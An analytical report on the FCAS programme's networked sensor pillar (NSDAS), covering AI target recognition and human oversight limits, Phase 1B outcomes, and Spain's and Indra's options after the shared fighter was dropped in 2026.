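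A made-up example shows how much this check could matter. Suppose an area contains 1,000 heavy trucks, of which 10 are SA-22s. The software correctly flags 9 of the 10, but also flags 5 percent of the other trucks, or about 50. Only 9 of the 59 alerts, about 15 percent, are correct. A second camera running the same software could easily repeat the same mistakes, so treating its results as independent would be another form of double counting. A radio receiver provides a different kind of evidence. If it detects the right radar signal from 80 percent of the flagged SA-22s and mistakenly links that signal to 2 percent of the other flagged trucks, about seven real targets and one false one remain.

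The receiver can also introduce an error. If a real SA-22 is transmitting near a construction truck, the software could match its signal to the truck. The crew would then see one symbol on the truck, apparently confirmed by two sensors. The heatmap wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it shows only how the software classified the image.

The case for using AI anyway is that crews can't do the work without it. According to the October 2021 minutes of the FCAS Forum, the German air force confirmed that recognising the target in the demonstrator's scenario without AI was "hopeless". A pilot in fog or under stress also acts on probabilities, so it is fairer to compare AI with a tired person looking at the same images than with a standard of certainty. Participants in the April meeting thought AI was better at sorting through many possible targets and people were better at resolving ambiguous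 ones.

That division of work requires time, which the crew may not have. The April minutes of the FCAS Forum give the usual time for a decision in an aircraft as 3 to 5 seconds and describe 30 seconds as very unrealistic. At the October meeting, participants accepted that operators couldn't fully oversee every AI process during a mission, and expected distributed sensors to make oversight more complex. They disagreed about what a confidence score should mean, since some people consider 80 percent high and others low. Rules of engagement wouldn't set a fixed percentage, and the person who acted would be legally responsible.

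Airbus planned for people to approve the combat cloud's recommendations in normal conditions. When events moved quickly, people would only decide whether to veto them, and the AI would automate the steps that followed. Airbus also said that a responsible human would have full control "at all times and in all circumstances". It is hard to see how both can be true, because if the crew has three seconds and can't check the data, failing to veto a recommendation is weak evidence that anyone agreed with it. *Meaningful human control and complex human-machine assemblages*, an essay on autonomous weapons, expresses a similar doubt that human control will amount to more than pressing a button at the last second.

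Participants at the March 2023 meeting cited Patriot, an American air-defence system, as a reassuring precedent. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) say that it had used highly automated functions for 30 years without raising significant questions. This is wrong, because Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war in 2003, killing three airmen. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile and that the crew had fired in self-defence. The crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace because the battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived. A human made the final decision, but based it on a wrong identification that the crew had little means of checking.

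Better explanations of the software's output could help in some cases. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) gives the example of a fishing boat that software can't clearly classify as civilian or military. A heatmap shows the operator that the boat's harpoon made the software lean towards "military", but this only helps if the operator has time to look at it. The forum's more practical suggestion was to collect and process information earlier, for example from satellites, so that the crew has longer to decide.

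## What did Phase 1B produce, and what happened to it in 2026?

Indra, Thales and FCMS began Phase 1B to settle the architecture of NSDAS, the networked sensor suite, and to develop its critical components. By December 2026, none of them had publicly reported a finished architecture, a completed design review, or a laboratory or flight test of any NSDAS component. They had probably built something, since Hensoldt alone had about €100 million for demonstrators, but outsiders can't tell what it was or how well it worked.

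### What the companies reported

Hensoldt aimed to finish its demonstrators by the end of 2025, but neither Hensoldt nor FCMS had publicly announced their completion by then. FCMS once reported good overall progress on its sensor concept, but Jennings (2020) covered that statement on 3 November 2020, almost three weeks before the sensors pillar had its first contract.

The companies did publicise three sets of tests that are easy to mistake for results from the sensors pillar:

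| Date | Who ran the tests | What they tested | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Indra | Nimbus, Indra's own combat cloud, in flight | Indra's own product |
| Up to March 2026 | SATNUS, the Spanish remote carrier company | Teaming software and onboard computers, in 31 flights | Remote carriers pillar |
| June 2026 | Hensoldt and Indra | A new Eurofighter radar, on the ground | Eurofighter programme |

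The Nimbus test came closest to the pillar's subject. Indra flew it from Rozas, an airfield in Galicia, combined the real aircraft with simulated ones, and sent the data to its analysis centre in Madrid. Indra Group said that Nimbus could connect new sensors with ones already in service. It also said, almost three years after the contract, that it was "working on" NSDAS, which would link many sensors into a "supersensor". Indra didn't report which sensors the aircraft carried or how accurate the combined picture was, so the test provides little evidence about data fusion.

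SATNUS, which led Spain's part of the remote carriers pillar, gave much more detail about its work. GMV, Sener and Grupo Oesía's subsidiary Tecnobit own the company. In its third campaign it made six flights, three with one aircraft and three with two, and Sener said it tested four prototypes of a computer that lets the carriers act autonomously. SATNUS made nine more flights in March 2026. Sener's *SATNUS successfully completes the fourth Pillar 3 flight demonstration campaign of NGWS/FCAS* (2026) described formation flying, evasive manoeuvres, mid-flight changes of mission, and navigation without outside signals. Up to three real carriers flew with two simulated ones, and representatives of all three governments watched the last three flights.

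One of those functions did involve sensing. A carrier detected another aircraft visually and calculated its distance. A camera can do this when the software knows the other aircraft's size: a carrier with a 3 m wingspan that fills 0.03 radians of the view is about 100 m away. This helps friendly aircraft keep formation, but it's of little use against an aircraft whose type the software hasn't identified. Visual ranging also doesn't test the radars, receivers or shared antennas that Indra's pillar was responsible for.

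The Eurofighter radar, called the ECRS Mk1, was the most advanced hardware of the three. Hensoldt's *Eurofighter Radar Mk1 begins testing in live operations* (2026) announced that a complete set, running its latest software, was tracking passing aircraft and aircraft flown specially for the tests. Hensoldt and Indra planned airborne trials for later in 2026. According to Janes, they were building the radar as subcontractors to Airbus. The two companies took on this work in 2020, before Phase 1B existed, so it is evidence of what they can build together but not of what Phase 1B produced.

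In June 2026, six Spanish companies signed a *Declaración conjunta de posicionamiento estratégico de la industria española* asking Spain to keep the work going. GMV, Grupo Oesía and Sener each cited the more than 30 SATNUS flights as proof of what they could do. Indra listed its four roles in the programme and its general expertise in radar, electronic warfare and optronics, but no result from the sensors pillar it led. Secrecy may be the reason, since a sensor's performance is more sensitive than a flight count. But if a demonstrator existed, or the partners had agreed on an architecture, Indra could have said so without revealing how either worked.

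### How this compares with the plan

The partners scheduled NSDAS flight demonstrations for Phase 2, starting around 2028, so the lack of sensor flights by 2026 isn't a missed deadline. The remote carriers pillar flew earlier because its software could go on small, cheap test aircraft.

No Phase 2 contract followed, so the nearly €5 billion planned for the later years was not released. The delay began well before the fighter project collapsed. In June 2026, the Spanish companies wrote that they had been waiting more than a year for a decision on whether the programme would continue.

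This hurt the sensors pillar because Phase 2 would have tested NSDAS's distributed network, which is still unproven. The network made NSDAS different, whereas better radars and infrared cameras would have been useful on any aircraft.

### Why the shared fighter ended

Merz and Macron dropped the fighter in June 2026 because Airbus and Dassault couldn't agree on how to build it together. In *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, Sprenger (2026) attributed the collapse to the two companies' years of disputes over leadership and intellectual property, neither of which was about sensors.

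The rest of FCAS was supposed to continue. Besides the German statement that the network would go on, Airbus says that development of the wider "System of Systems" is going ahead "as originally planned". But it also says the Phase 1B contracts finish at the end of 2026, and it doesn't mention any replacements. Its claim is therefore a statement of intent until a government pays for the next phase.

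### What happened to the sensors pillar?

The three governments have not published any decision that mentions the sensors pillar. They haven't said whether it ended with the fighter or continues with the combat cloud, and either would be reasonable. A passive receiver on a remote carrier could supply data to the cloud without a new fighter. An antenna shaped to fit the fighter's skin no longer has an aircraft to go on, though some of its electronics and software might work elsewhere.

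The pillar's end date is also unclear. Three and a half years from the contract award in December 2022 would be June 2026. Airbus gives the end of that year for the FCAS contracts as a whole, and the Spanish companies wrote in their declaration that the Phase 1B contracts "have ended or will expire in the coming months". None of these accounts gives a date for sensors, and they could all be right if the companies' contracts ran for different periods or some were extended.

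Who may use the results matters even more, and the contract terms on this are not public. Defence research contracts commonly distinguish between background knowledge, which a company brings with it, and foreground knowledge, which it creates with the customer's money. Suppose Thales brought in an existing method for switching an antenna between radar and jamming, and Indra designed part of the NSDAS architecture around it. Indra might be free to reuse its own design, but it would still need to license the method from Thales or replace it. The three governments might also have rights, perhaps limited to certain uses. Without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell how much of NSDAS Indra could take to another fighter.

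### What Spain did to keep the work going

The six signatories of the Spanish declaration were Airbus Defence and Space, GMV, Grupo Oesía, Indra, ITP Aero and Sener. They signed on 11 June at the headquarters of TEDAE, the industry association. According to their press release, *Unidos por la seguridad europea* (2026), they offered to work with whichever European countries the defence ministry chose. They wanted a new system in service around 2040. Their main worry was that if the contracts ran out, companies would move their engineers to other projects and struggle to rebuild the teams later.

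German companies published a similar appeal the same day. Their group, Team Gen 6, has eight members, including Hensoldt, Diehl Defence and Rohde & Schwarz. Those three and ESG, which Hensoldt bought in 2024, made up FCMS. Indra's German sensor partners therefore stayed together after the fighter project ended, which makes it easier for Spain and Germany to continue the work without France.

Spain already had a national programme that it could still use, SIAGEN (Sistema Integral Aéreo de Última Generación), which has run since late 2025 as one of the defence ministry's special modernisation programmes. It develops technologies to complement the NGWS, and Indra coordinates its industrial side, as it did for Spain's part of FCAS. The ministry also funds concept studies and experiments under a related heading, "FCAS Nacional". The companies said this would soften the effect of Phase 1B ending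 but would preserve only part of Spain's capabilities, mainly during 2026. They published no breakdown for sensors.

Pita (2026) reported in *Defensa lanza un plan de transición de 1.000 millones para la industria* that the Spanish defence ministry would give companies such as Indra and Airbus bridging contracts worth more than €1 billion from 2027 to 2029. The contracts would let them keep developing key technologies while Spain negotiated a new fighter, most likely with Germany. Pita's article cited unnamed ministry sources and appeared on LibreRed, a small news site. The ministry doesn't appear to have published the plan, and no major outlet seems to have confirmed it, so the figure is far less certain than the value of the Phase 1B contract.

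If the figure is right, Spain would be spending at about the same rate as before. A billion euros over three years is about €333 million a year, while a third of the €3.2 billion contract, spread over three and a half years, was about €305 million a year. But Spain was previously paying for a place in a programme where France and Germany covered the other two thirds. Spending the same amount alone could keep Indra's engineers employed, but it wouldn't replace the sensors that Thales and the German companies were developing.

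### Where could the work go next?

Most of the options depend on Germany, which hadn't chosen a new fighter by early December 2026. dpa-AFX (2026) reported in *Pistorius* that Defence Minister Boris Pistorius expected a decision in principle by the end of March 2027. He said Germany could join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are building a fighter for 2035, or Airbus could develop one with other European partners for the early 2040s. Prior (2026) reported in *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision* that the ministry had also raised the idea of buying more American F-35s to fill the gap. Buying F-35s would not help Indra's sensor work, because the F-35 comes with its own sensors.

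#### A German, Spanish and Swedish fighter

On 22 October, POLITICO reported on an internal paper in which German defence ministry officials called a partnership with Sweden and Spain "more advantageous and more promising" than GCAP. Some press coverage that month, based on this report, gave the impression that Germany had settled on the two countries. But Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*, pointed out that the paper wasn't a government decision and that nobody knew whether Pistorius agreed with it. Someone may have leaked it to get Germany better terms from the GCAP countries.

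The officials argued that Germany, Sweden and Spain have similar military needs and are starting from similar positions. They proposed a joint company between Airbus and the Swedish manufacturer Saab, with Saab's Gripen E fighter as a technological bridge until the new aircraft was ready. They also doubted that Airbus could work on equal terms with Britain's BAE Systems, according to Libertad Digital's *Los funcionarios alemanes apuesta por crear un caza de sexta generación* (2026). In November, Volker Mayer-Lay, a member of parliament who handles air force matters for Merz's party, also wanted a partnership with Sweden and Spain and possibly Canada, hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026) reported.

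There are also good reasons for doubt. Linnemann noted that Sweden had made no firm commitment and was at an earlier stage of planning than Germany. The partners would have to set up new government structures and divide the work again, and Airbus might not get on better with Saab than it did with Dassault. Reuters, in an analysis carried by Euronext, also questioned how closely German and Swedish requirements match.

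This option still suits Indra best. A fighter for the early 2040s fits the NSDAS timetable, and Indra could contribute both its experience of leading the architecture work and the radar it is testing with Hensoldt. Spain's government would also take part when the partners divide the work.

Indra would find it harder to lead the sensors again. Hensoldt has the larger part of the Eurofighter radar award and the broadest sensor role in FCMS, so Germany could easily propose it as sensor lead on a fighter that Germany pays for. Saab is a strong competitor in electronic warfare, and Germany has chosen its Arexis equipment, which locates and jams enemy radars, for a specialised version of the Eurofighter. In FCAS, Spain's claim to the sensors rested partly on Germany and France having most of the other leads. With Saab as a major partner, the division of leads would have to be renegotiated from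 the beginning.

#### Joining GCAP

GCAP is much further ahead. On 8 October the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signalled that Germany could join, and Berlin agreed to explore the idea. Großwald's *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan* (2026) quoted Germany's position as "neither a decision nor a pre-decision". Pistorius wanted to know whether German entry would delay the aircraft, which Japan in particular needs on time.

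GCAP's sensors are a poor opening for Indra because Leonardo's British and Italian businesses, the Italian company ELT Group and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric already share the work on the aircraft's sensors and communications. Their planned suite combines sensing with non-kinetic effects, so it overlaps almost entirely with NSDAS. Leonardo is also developing Britain's own new Eurofighter radar, the ECRS Mk2, which makes it a direct rival to Indra and Hensoldt.

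Indra could offer individual components, work on remote carriers, or integration for the Spanish air force. Even for that, Spain would have to join or reach its own agreement, because German membership wouldn't bring it in automatically. Reuters reported that the 2035 deadline made it difficult to offer Germany more than a junior role, and a country that joined after Germany would probably get less.

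#### Using the technology without a new fighter

Indra can use some of what it learned before a new fighter is ready. Airbus expects better shared situational awareness in the late 2020s and upgraded Eurofighters flying with uncrewed aircraft in the early 2030s. Indra is already the second-largest supplier of Eurofighter avionics, according to the Spanish declaration, and it has the ECRS Mk1 radar, Nimbus and the SIAGEN work. Software that combines tracks, corrects for delay or divides tasks among sensors could move to these aircraft more easily than antennas built for a stealth fighter's skin.

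This is the most realistic short-term use, but it is a smaller job than Indra had in FCAS. The Eurofighter's shape limits where engineers can put new antennas, and its existing sensors come from several companies, each with its own interfaces. Indra would be improving parts of an aircraft that others designed, whereas in FCAS it had expected to help define the sensors from the start.

#### Thales as a rival

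In all three cases Indra would probably lose Thales as its closest partner. Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, told the French Senate on 1 July that his company could build the next fighter without Germany or Spain, using Safran for the engine and Thales for the systems (Großwald, *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture*, 2026). By October, according to Libertad Digital, France had decided to build its own fighter. Thales could then use what it learned in Phase 1B, within the contract's limits, on an aircraft that competes with Indra's for export orders.
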